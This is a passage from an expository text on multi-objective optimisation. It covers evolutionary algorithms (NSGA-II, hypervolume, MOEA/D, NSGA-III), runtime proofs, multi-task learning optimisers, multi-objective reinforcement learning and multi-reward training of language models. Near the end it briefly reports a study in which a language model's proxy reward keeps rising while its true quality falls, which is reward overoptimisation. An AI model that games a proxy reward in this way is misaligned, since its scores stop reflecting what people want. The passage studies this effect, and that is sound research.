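The *crowding distance* measures how much space a candidate has around it on the front. For each criterion, the algorithm sorts the front by score, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours, and divides it by the range of scores across the front. It then adds up the results for all the criteria. Candidates with the lowest or highest score on any criterion get an infinite distance, so they rank ahead of the rest of the front.

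Suppose the six programs are three parents and three children. B's count is zero and F's is one, so removing B brings F down to zero, and F forms the second front. The first front has these crowding distances:

| Version | Gap in speed | Gap in accuracy | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | infinite |
| B | (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5 | (9 − 5)/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| C | (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5 | (7 − 4)/8 = 0.375 | 0.875 |
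| D | (9 − 5)/8 = 0.5 | (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| E | – | – | infinite |

Only three programs can survive. A and E do, C and F are eliminated, and the algorithm chooses at random between B and D, which tie for the last place.

NSGA-II chooses parents by repeatedly drawing two candidates and taking the one from the better front, or the less crowded one if they share a front.

Spacing is a reasonable aim when the developer's preferences are unknown, but it is still a preference. It keeps the two most lopsided programs and drops the most balanced one, C. Dropping C can also make the population worse, because a new program with scores (5, 4.5) would then enter the first front. C would have dominated that program, but neither B nor D does. Emmerich and Deutz report that NSGA-II can deteriorate in this way, but that the effect tends to disappear in larger populations.

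### Hypervolume

A single number for the quality of a whole set helps in comparing two populations or deciding which candidate to drop. The most popular such measure is the *hypervolume*, which Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced in the late 1990s as the "size of the space covered". It is the area (with two criteria) or volume (with three) of all the points that are at least as good as a chosen *reference point* and that some member of the set matches or dominates.

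From the reference point (0, 0), A to E cover a staircase-shaped area. E covers a strip 9 wide and 1 high. Above it, D adds a strip 8 wide and 3 high, C adds 5 × 1, B adds 4 × 2, and A adds 1 × 2. The total area is 9 + 24 + 5 + 8 + 2 = 48. F adds nothing because B already covers all of F's area.

If one set dominates another, it also has the larger hypervolume, provided that all the options are better than the reference point on every criterion. Set Y dominates set Z when each member of Z is matched or dominated by some member of Y, but the reverse is not true. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, write that only measures based on hypervolume are known to have this property. A larger hypervolume does not always mean a better set, though. D alone covers 32 and B alone covers 28, yet neither dominates the other.

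The SMS-EMOA algorithm uses hypervolume instead of crowding distance. It adds one child at a time, sorts the population into fronts, and drops the program in the last front with the smallest area that no other program covers. This area is (4 − 1) × (7 − 5) = 6 for B, and the areas for A to E are 2, 6, 1, 9 and 1. SMS-EMOA would drop F first and then either C or E, whereas NSGA-II would never drop E. The total hypervolume cannot fall, so the population cannot get worse as it can under NSGA-II.

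These areas depend on where the analyst puts the reference point and on how the criteria are scaled:

| Version | Area from (0, 0) | Area from (−10, −10) | Area from (0, 0), accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 22 | 32 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 72 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| E | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Moving the reference point far from the front makes the two ends the most valuable and does not change the value of the programs between them. Moving it to (1, 1) would make both ends worthless. Doubling every accuracy score would double every area and change no decision, but squaring the scores makes B more valuable than D. None of these changes affects dominance, so hypervolume depends on a judgement about the reference point and the scale of the scores that dominance does not require.

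In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (2009), Auger, Bader and colleagues worked out which parts of a two-criteria front the indicator favours. When a fixed number of points is placed to maximize hypervolume, the points are evenly spaced on a straight front. On a curved front, their density along the horizontal axis approaches proportionality to the square root of the slope as the number of points grows. With speed on that axis, there are twice as many points per unit of speed where gaining one unit means losing four units of accuracy as where it means losing one.

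They also found that some fronts have ends that a set of this kind never includes, wherever the reference point is. Suppose an engineer wants low cost and low delay, and a cost of x between 0 and 1 gives a delay of 1 − √x. Spending 0.0001 cuts the delay by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. Moving a point slightly inwards from the free option therefore always gains more area than it loses. Under Geoffrion's definition, the free option is improperly efficient for the same reason, but an engineer with no budget would still want to see it.

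Auger, Bader and colleagues propose letting users build their preferences into the hypervolume measure by giving some regions more weight (*Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*).

Hypervolume is also slow to compute when there are many criteria. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Even finding the option that contributes least to the hypervolume is #P-hard. The HypE algorithm instead estimates the volumes from random samples.

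### MOEA/D

Zhang and Li (2007), in *MOEA/D*, returned to scalarization but solved many scalar problems in a single run. Their algorithm starts from an evenly spread list of weights. Each set of weights defines a subproblem, and the population holds the best option found so far for each one. Subproblems with similar weights are neighbours and should have similar solutions, so they share what they find:

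1. For each subproblem in turn, pick two of its neighbours and make a child from their current options.
2. Score the child on each neighbouring subproblem, and replace the current option wherever the child is better.
3. Keep a separate archive of all the nondominated options found so far.

The choice of scalarization matters here too. Weighted sums would never find C, but the Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point (9, 9), can find all five efficient programs:

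| Weight on speed | Weight on accuracy | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | C |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | D |
| 1 | 0 | E |

Suppose the middle subproblem holds F, whose largest weighted shortfall is 3. If a child of B and D is C, whose largest weighted shortfall is 2, C replaces F there. C doesn't replace B or D, which are better for their own weights.

The population stays diverse because the subproblems differ, so the algorithm needs no measure of crowding. The user must choose how many subproblems count as neighbours. If there are too few, the parents are nearly identical and the child barely differs from them. If there are too many, both parents may be poor solutions to the subproblem being solved.

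In Zhang and Li's tests on continuous problems, the Chebyshev version performed about as well as NSGA-II. Another version did much better than NSGA-II on problems with three criteria. It draws a line from the ideal point for each set of weights and searches for an option close to both the ideal point and the line. Its solutions are more evenly spaced, but the user has to set a penalty for distance from the line.

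### When there are many criteria

Dominance can guide a search only if it ranks candidates, and it ranks fewer pairs of them as criteria are added. Suppose that two options have random, independent scores on k criteria. Each has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being better than the other on all k, so dominance ranks the pair with probability 2 × 2⁻ᵏ = 2^(1−k). This probability is 1/2 for two criteria, 1/4 for three, and 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent, for ten. With ten criteria, dominance would rank only about 39 of the 19,900 pairs among 200 random candidates.

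Most of the population is then in the first front from the start, and NSGA-II selects almost entirely by crowding distance. But a candidate may be far from the others because it is bad. With two criteria, the slowest program on a front is also the most accurate, which is a reason to keep it. With three criteria, a front might consist of (1, 5, 5), (2, 9, 1) and (2, 1, 9). The first program is the slowest and is not the best on any criterion, yet NSGA-II gives it an infinite crowding distance.

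Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, cite two experimental studies that fit this explanation. In 2003 Khare, Yao and Deb found that NSGA-II had increasing trouble reaching the front as the number of criteria rose from two to eight. In 2007 Purshouse and Fleming found that the share of nondominated candidates rose rapidly to 100 per cent, while few children dominated any existing candidate.

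Deb and Himanshu Jain responded with NSGA-III in 2014. It sorts candidates into fronts like NSGA-II, but replaces crowding distance with a set of *reference points* that stand for different trade-offs:

1. Rescale the criteria so that their ranges are comparable.
2. Draw a line from the ideal point through each reference point, and assign each candidate to the nearest line.
3. Give the next free place to a candidate on the line that has the fewest survivors so far, and repeat until the places run out.

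A candidate therefore survives because it represents a trade-off that few others represent, and a bad score on one criterion no longer guarantees it a place. But covering all trade-offs evenly requires many lines. If the shares given to the criteria are multiples of one-twelfth, there are 91 lines for three criteria and 293,930 for ten. Using multiples of one-third reduces the number for ten criteria to 220, but each of those lines gives weight to at most three criteria.

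MOEA/D, hypervolume-based algorithms, and Fonseca and Fleming's goal-based method can all rank candidates that dominance leaves unranked. Goals have the advantage that the decision maker states them openly. Weights and reference points also favour some parts of the front, but users may accept the software's defaults without noticing this preference.

### Benchmarks and their critics

Researchers usually judge these algorithms by running them on test problems. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, complained that most earlier comparisons were qualitative and covered only a few methods. They compared four algorithms numerically on a knapsack problem. Many later studies rank algorithms by the hypervolume of their results, so the ranking depends on the reference point used to calculate it.

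In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues found no agreement about where to put the reference point. A common rule is to place it slightly beyond the *nadir point*, which combines the worst scores on each objective found on the front. On one popular test problem, studies used a point 1, 10, 40 or 100 per cent worse than the nadir point, and one used the nadir point itself.

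To test whether this matters, they used SMS-EMOA to search for the 50 points with the largest hypervolume, using five different reference points. One test problem had three criteria to minimise and a triangular front. Each corner of the triangle was worst on one criterion and best on the other two. Four of the five reference points led to the same set. They then turned the triangle upside down, so that each corner was best on one criterion and worst on the other two. All 50 points lay inside this triangle when the reference point was the nadir point, but 49 lay on its edges when the reference point was ten times as far out.

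The difference arises because moving the reference point away from the first triangle adds volume only to its three corners, while moving it away from the inverted triangle adds volume to every point on the edges. Moving the reference point could therefore reverse the ranking of two algorithms on the inverted triangle.

Ishibuchi and colleagues propose choosing the reference point so that evenly spread points on a flat front score well and all contribute similar amounts. This would make comparisons more consistent, but it assumes that users want an even spread. A developer who will never accept an accuracy below 4 gains nothing from good coverage of the part of the front below that level.

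The shape of a test problem's Pareto front can also favour some algorithms. Evenly spaced weights for three criteria form a triangle, so they match a triangular front well, but on an inverted triangular front many of them point to places where the front does not exist. Good results for MOEA/D or NSGA-III on the usual triangular problems may therefore be weak evidence of how they perform on fronts of other shapes.

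### Proofs about running time

Mathematicians can avoid choosing a quality measure by asking how long an algorithm takes to find every point on the front. So far they can answer this only for simple problems. A standard example is OneMinMax, in which each option is a string of n zeros and ones, and the two criteria are the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is efficient, so the algorithm only has to spread out along the front, which has n + 1 points.

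*Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng, 2021) gave the first runtime proofs for NSGA-II. If the population size N is at least four times the size of the front, NSGA-II finds the whole front of OneMinMax in expected time at most proportional to Nn log n. If the population is the same size as the front, NSGA-II misses a fixed fraction of the points for a number of generations that grows exponentially with n.

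The factor of four allows for copies, meaning candidates with the same scores. NSGA-II sorts copies next to one another on each criterion, and only the two at the ends of the run have a neighbour with a different score. Copies that are never at an end get a crowding distance of zero. With two criteria, at most four copies of each front point can therefore have a positive distance. A population four times as large as the front has room for all of these, so NSGA-II never loses a front point it has found.

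Zheng and Doerr showed that this fails with three or more criteria. Their three-criteria version uses the number of zeros in the whole string, the number of ones in its first half, and the number of ones in its second half. For strings of length 100, the front has 51 × 51 = 2,601 points. But the three criteria take only 101 + 51 + 51 = 203 different values in total, and each value gives at most two candidates a positive distance, so at most 406 candidates have a positive crowding distance.

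Suppose the parents and children together include four copies of every front point. NSGA-II has to delete half of these copies, and chooses at random among those with a distance of zero. If all four copies of a point have a distance of zero, the point has about a 7 per cent chance of disappearing. Each generation therefore loses around 160 points. Mutation finds some of them again, but the next deletion removes others. Zheng and Doerr proved that the population keeps missing a fixed fraction of the front for an exponentially long time, even if it is many times larger than the front.

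Ties are not the only problem. Zheng and Doerr give an example of five candidates with four criteria:

| Candidate | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| T | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |

P is far from all the others, while Q and R are nearly identical, as are S and T. Deleting one candidate from either pair would lose almost nothing. But on each criterion alone, P sits between two very close neighbours, so its crowding distance is only 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08, and NSGA-II deletes it first. This can't happen with two criteria, because sorting a front by one criterion also sorts it by the other in reverse, so a candidate has the same neighbours on both.

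Some repairs work better than others:

- Deleting one candidate at a time and recalculating the distances helps with two criteria. It doesn't help with three or more on this problem, because deleting a candidate with a distance of zero leaves all the other distances unchanged.
- Treating candidates with equal scores differently solves the three-criterion version of OneMinMax. It doesn't help with the five candidates above, which all have different scores.
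- Keeping every nondominated option, with no limit on the population, avoids the problem entirely. Zheng and Doerr prove that simple algorithms of this kind find the whole front, but see little evidence that they do well in practice.
- Replacing crowding distance with reference points also works. Simon Wietheger and Benjamin Doerr analysed NSGA-III in *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022), and it does not have NSGA-II's difficulty. With enough reference points, each point on the front has a line to itself and keeps its place.

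These proofs concern a problem in which every option is efficient, so they do not show how quickly an algorithm reaches a front that is hard to find. But the five candidates could occur in any problem with four criteria, and Zheng and Doerr expect NSGA-II to have similar trouble with many other problems, including continuous ones. An engineer with three or more criteria has good reason to choose another algorithm.

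Work in 2026 has extended the proofs to more algorithms and more realistic problems. *SPEA2+* (2026) changes how SPEA2, another widely used algorithm, estimates crowding, and gives guarantees for the new version. *Provable Speedups From Dynamic Population Sizes in Evolutionary Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) lets the population size change during the search. *First Mathematical Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2026) extends the analysis from strings of zeros and ones to variables that can take more than two values, and *First Mathematical Runtime Analyses of Evolutionary Multitask Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) covers algorithms that work on several problems at once.

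*Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization as Consensus Search* (2026) studies decisions in which several parties each have their own criteria, and analyses crossover between the parties' candidates. Ann and Bob would face this kind of problem if they had to agree on one of the developer's programs and each cared about several of its features.

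## Machine learning with several objectives, 2012 to the present

Evolutionary search needs only each candidate's scores, but it has to try many of them. Engineers who train neural networks usually have more information. A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, often millions of adjustable numbers, and software can calculate how a small change in each one would affect the results. Researchers have used this information to train networks that do several tasks, programs that earn several kinds of reward, and language models that should be both helpful and harmless.

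### A step that improves every loss

Neural networks learn by reducing a *loss*, a measure of error, so smaller is better here. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. With two losses, a step that lowers one may raise the other.

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to find a step that lowers all the losses. The method finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, d, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and then moves the parameters against d. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), d is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step of size t lowers each loss by about 0.5t.

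For two gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on g₁ is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²,

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), and a step against it would lower the first loss but raise the second. The formula gives α = 3/13 and d = (2/13, 10/13). Moving against d lowers both losses at the same rate, 8/13.

This works for any number of losses. Here gᵢ is the gradient of loss i, and d is the shortest weighted average of the gradients. When we move against d, loss i falls at the rate gᵢ·d. That rate is at least |d|², because otherwise shifting the average slightly towards gᵢ would make it shorter than d. So every loss falls unless d is zero.

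If d is zero, no direction lowers every loss at a positive rate, so the method stops at what is called a *Pareto stationary* point. For smooth losses and unconstrained parameters, every efficient point is stationary, but a stationary point need not be efficient. Pareto's 1906 definition had the same weakness because it also covered only very small movements.

The method also has no rule for choosing among the efficient points. Take a network with two parameters, a and b, and losses (a − 1)² + b² and (a + 1)² + b². The efficient points are those with b = 0 and a between −1 and 1. From (0.5, 1), the gradients are (−1, 2) and (3, 2), and their shortest weighted average is (0, 2), so the method goes straight to (0.5, 0) and stops. From (−0.5, 1) it goes to (−0.5, 0). The starting point, which engineers usually set at random, therefore determines the trade-off between the losses. Minimising the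 sum of the losses leads to (0, 0) from either start.

Désidéri's earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), proposed an optional second phase, a game between the criteria that begins after the first phase has reached the Pareto set. *PMGDA* (2024) instead builds a user's preference into the search.

### One network for several tasks

A driverless car may need to label the objects in a camera image, separate one pedestrian from the next and estimate distances. One network can do all three if the tasks share most of its layers and each has a small part of its own. Sharing reduces computation, and what the network learns for one task may help with another. But a change to the shared layers that improves one task can also make another worse.

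Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied Désidéri's method to such networks. They argued that minimising a weighted sum of losses makes sense only when the tasks do not compete. That claim is too strong, because Kuhn and Tucker had shown that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always leads to an efficient option. The problems with weighted sums are that somebody has to find good weights, and that some efficient options may not minimise the sum for any set of weights.

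Désidéri's method was too slow for large networks because it needs a separate gradient for every task, each with millions of entries. Sener and Koltun instead calculated the gradients with respect to the output of the shared layers, which takes a single backward pass through those layers. With 40 tasks, this cut training time from 430 hours to 16. They proved that, under a mild condition, the resulting step still lowers every loss.

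The 40 tasks required the network to recognise attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 8.25 per cent, compared with 9.62 for equal weights and 8.77 for 40 separate networks. On images of two overlapping digits, their network identified both digits about as accurately as two separate networks did, and none of the fixed weights they tried gave similar accuracy.

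Many other specialised optimisers followed. PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), this leaves (2, 2) and (0, 1), and a small step against their sum lowers both losses. Nash-MTL treats the tasks as players in a bargaining game and uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose each step.

### The dispute over weighted sums

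In 2022 two groups tested whether these optimisers were worth their added complexity. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with the simplest alternative, adding up the losses with equal weights. Every method had standard protection against *overfitting*, which is learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. On digits, faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks, no special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. The plain sum was also much faster. With 50 robot tasks, it took about 15 hours per run, while PCGrad and two other methods each took more than a week.

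Kurin and colleagues suggest that special optimisers seemed to perform well because they stop before they overfit. In the two-parameter example, Désidéri's method stops at (0.5, 0), although moving to (0, 0) would reduce the total loss. On CelebA, stopping plain-sum training at the right moment gave comparable results.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the task weights. They trained 54 networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine sets of weights and six learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The results of the special optimisers all lay on the front formed by these networks, not beyond it. Most of these optimisers changed the task weights very little during training, so they behaved much like weighted sums.

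The special optimisers fared worse when Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on new text for both languages at once, but the special optimisers chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. Calculating separate gradients had also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Using that time to train a network with four times as many layers improved the whole Pareto front.

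Xin and colleagues attribute the large gains reported in earlier studies to poorly tuned comparisons. In their translation tests, results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. Published CelebA errors ranged from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent for Désidéri's method and from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent for weighted sums, so a researcher could cite published results in favour of either.

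Other researchers replied that weighted sums can fail in theory and in practice. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear networks whose shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks. If the layer is at least as wide, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, and any positive weights achieve this. In the narrowest case, where the shared layer outputs a single number, weighted sums can reach the whole front, under technical assumptions, only if we can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated.

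One flip is always enough with two tasks, but it may not be with three. If each pair were equally likely to have a positive or a negative correlation, independently of the others, the condition would hold half the time for three tasks and about once in 70 billion times for ten. When it fails, the front has valleys that contain some of the most balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues tested this on three tasks from a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random sets of weights. Nearly all the results lay near the corners or edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks, while Désidéri's method reached the middle.

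This shows that weighted sums have a limitation, but only for small linear networks in two extreme cases. Hu and colleagues do not dispute the earlier experiments, but they point out that the theorem behind weighted sums requires convexity. Neural networks lack convexity, so the theorem cannot explain why weighted sums do so well.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argued that the 2022 tests had been too easy. They measured how much better or worse a shared network did than separate ones, as an average percentage:

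| Problem | Equal weights | Tuned fixed weights | Best special optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, redraw another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Equal weights did badly on all three. They did well only when the tasks' gradients pointed in similar directions. But other fixed weights nearly matched the best optimiser, which supports Xin and colleagues. Gama and Grassi found those weights by running a special optimiser, recording the weights it settled on, and training again with them, rather than by trial and error. On the molecules, one set of weights found this way gave results from about −50 to −95 per cent, so the method can be unreliable.

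The dispute has therefore narrowed to how much computation it takes to find good weights. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, search for them by training a population of networks, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes a way to find them within a single training run. A special optimiser such as Nash-MTL may also be worth using, because one run produces a reasonable set of weights, while trying every combination of ten values for each of eleven weights would take far too long.

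The basic training method matters too. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reports that equal weights solve a standard test problem when combined with Adam, a common method that adapts the size of each step. Adam also uses momentum, so a typical update is nine parts old direction and one part new. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that this dilutes the balanced step computed by special multi-task optimisers, which may partly explain their small gains. Removing momentum from Adam improved all four special optimisers they tested, though two of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. With Muon, a newer method, removing momentum made the results far worse.

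*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) presents a proof by ChatGPT that a version of Désidéri's method for noisy gradients converges faster than earlier proofs guaranteed. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) still follows the practice that Xin and colleagues criticised. It compares a new optimiser with seven others at their default settings, so its results do not show how the others would do after tuning.

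### Rewards, averages and single runs

Hu and colleagues also suggest making weighted sums sufficient by choosing between two networks at random each time. The average losses then lie on the straight line between those of the two networks, which fills in any dent in the front. The same idea has a long history in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is a *policy*. When there are several rewards, such as speed and safety for a delivery robot, each policy has an average score for each reward.

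Suppose three policies have the same scores as programs B (4, 7), C (5, 5) and D (8, 4). No weighted sum selects C, which is an unsupported option. But a robot can toss a coin before each run to choose between B and D, and its average score of (6, 5.5) dominates C. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that a single policy can reproduce such a mixture and earn the weighted average of the two returns. If only averages matter, weighted sums are therefore enough, because they find B and D, and mixing those two gives every point on the line between them.

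But averages may not be what matters. If we judge each run by its lower score, C is worth 5 every time, while the coin toss is worth only 4, whichever way it lands. Researchers distinguish two ways of applying a *utility function* u, which turns a list of scores G into one number:

- *Scalarised expected return* is u(E[G]), the utility of the average scores.
- *Expected scalarised return* is E[u(G)], the average utility of single runs.

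They always agree when u is a weighted sum. For other functions they can differ, and *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third possibility, which is to apply u at every time step and add up the results. The table compares all three when u is the lower score and we average scores over the steps of a run:

| Policy | Utility of average scores | Average utility of runs | Average utility of steps |
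|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between B and D before each run | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternate between B and D within each run | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Every behaviour in each row is good by some standard, and which column to use depends on who bears the result and when. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports that Diederik Roijers and colleagues recommended using average scores when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate. This applies to a company with a thousand delivery robots. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the opposite case of a patient whose treatment may cure the disease but cause side effects. The patient will have the treatment only once and doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients.

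*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50 per cent more than another on both rewards but has zero utility in every run. Someone who cares about single runs should choose the other policy, even though it is dominated on average. So before calling a policy efficient, we have to decide whether the criteria are averages or the results of each run. Harsanyi's theorem raises a similar question about lotteries that affect several people.

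Judging single runs also makes learning harder. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that this split fails when a non-linear utility applies to a whole run. If u is the lower of the two scores, a robot that has earned 8 for speed and 0 for safety should concentrate on safety, while one with the opposite scores should concentrate on speed. The best action depends on the rewards so far, so the policy has to keep track of them.

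Many recent systems still use weighted sums. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds them at the core of methods that look quite different, including population searches and constrained training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation test problems, reports that weighted sums do poorly when the front has deep dents. In its tests, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method was the most reliable, as measured by hypervolume. That method needs an ideal point, which the program has to estimate as it learns. These findings are consistent with the coin-toss argument, because dents matter when a policy cannot mix or when its user would not accept a mixture.

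### Language models with several rewards

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, the most harmless reply to a question about medicines may be a refusal, which does not help a nurse who needs to know the safe dose.

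The usual approach is to add up the rewards with fixed weights. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues instead proposed maximising helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Haimes and colleagues had introduced this kind of limit in 1971. Because the limit applies to an average, a model can meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

Adding rewards can also hide differences between them. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software subtracts their average total reward from each total and divides by the spread. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the second response is better on one reward and equal on the other, the totals might be 0 and 1. If it is better on both, the totals are 0 and 2. After rescaling, both cases become −1 and +1, so the model learns no more from the larger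 improvement. GDPO, a correction that researchers at NVIDIA proposed in January 2026, rescales each reward separately before adding them, so the second response gets +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. A further rescaling across the whole batch keeps these proportions. In their tests on mathematics, coding and software tool use, GDPO gave more correct answers than GRPO and kept better to limits on format or length.

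With any of these methods, a developer who wants a different balance has to train the model again. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues found a cheaper way in 2023, which they called *rewarded soups*. They start with one model and train a separate copy for each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where θ₁ might be the parameters of the helpful copy and θ₂ those of the harmless one. Changing λ from 0 to 1 gives a whole range of models from only two training runs. In tests on text and images, the results came close to those of training a new model for each set of weights.

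Tossing a coin to choose between the two models gives, in expectation, the average of their scores. Averaging their parameters instead creates a single model, which could in principle produce nonsense, but copies that start from the same model usually stay similar enough for averaging to work. If each reward is a concave function of λ, the averaged model scores at least as well as the coin toss on both rewards. It also behaves the same way every time, which matters to someone who cares about individual responses.

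Another approach is to train one model that takes the preference as an input. In Rewards-in-Context (Rui Yang and colleagues, 2024), the training examples include the scores that each response received. The user then writes the scores they want into the prompt. Yang and colleagues reported that this took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several sets of weights. The approach lets the user choose the trade-off instead of the developer, as interactive methods did in decision analysis, though the developer still chooses which scores a user can ask for.

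### Keeping several prompts

Developers can also improve an AI system by rewriting its prompts instead of adjusting its parameters. In 2025, Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA, an evolutionary method for rewriting prompts. A language model reads records of what went wrong under the current prompt and proposes a new one, which the software then tests on a set of examples.

GEPA treats each example as a criterion. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one example, removes those that others dominate, and picks the next one to improve at random, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. Always improving the prompt with the best average can get the search stuck, because a prompt with a useful idea for one unusual problem may have a poor average and be lost. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20 per cent with up to 35 times fewer trial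 runs.

GEPA does not keep the full Pareto set. If speed and accuracy were the two examples, it would keep only A and E, because B, C and D are not the best on either. With hundreds of examples, many of them scored only as right or wrong, ties are common and GEPA loses less of the set. It uses dominance to guide the search, but at the end it returns the prompt with the highest average score, which weights all examples equally.

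### What a better front shows

Papers about these methods often report that a new one "improves the Pareto front", meaning that every old option has a new one that scores at least as well. This would be a strong result if the scores measured exactly what people want, but a reward model only predicts what people prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how training a language model on such predictions affects its responses. They used a large reward model in place of real people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As the language model trained on a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. A Pareto front based on imperfect scores can therefore improve while the responses get worse.

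Random errors cause a separate problem, because a front selects the options with the luckiest scores. If a hundred equally good models differed only through independent errors in their two measured scores, about five of them would still form the front on average. Xin and colleagues found signs of this effect on CelebA. For weighted sums, the average error was 8.73 per cent on the data they had used to choose the best network, but 9.23 per cent on new data. The gap was larger than the differences between the methods they tested. Developers can reduce this problem by retesting the chosen models on new data, and they can reduce the problem of imperfect scores by asking people to judge the responses directly.

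Even if the scores were perfect, someone would still have to decide whose weights to use. Xin and colleagues showed that the ranking of optimisers changed with the importance of French relative to Chinese, although most papers report only one average. In online shops, the weights also affect how benefits are divided between people. Zheng and Wang (2021), in *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, note that recommending more expensive items may raise sellers' profits at the expense of buyers. The platform sets the weights and has its own interest in the result. Making a language model more helpful but less harmless may likewise benefit its user and harm someone outside the conversation, and letting the user set the balance would not protect that person.

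A better front also does not guarantee that the next product is better for everyone. Suppose a developer has released B, with a speed of 4 and an accuracy of 7, and then adds one point to both scores of every program. The new front dominates the old one, but if the developer releases the improved D, with a speed of 9 and an accuracy of 5, users who need accuracy lose two points. Samuelson's test for national income likewise did not guarantee that everyone would end up better off.
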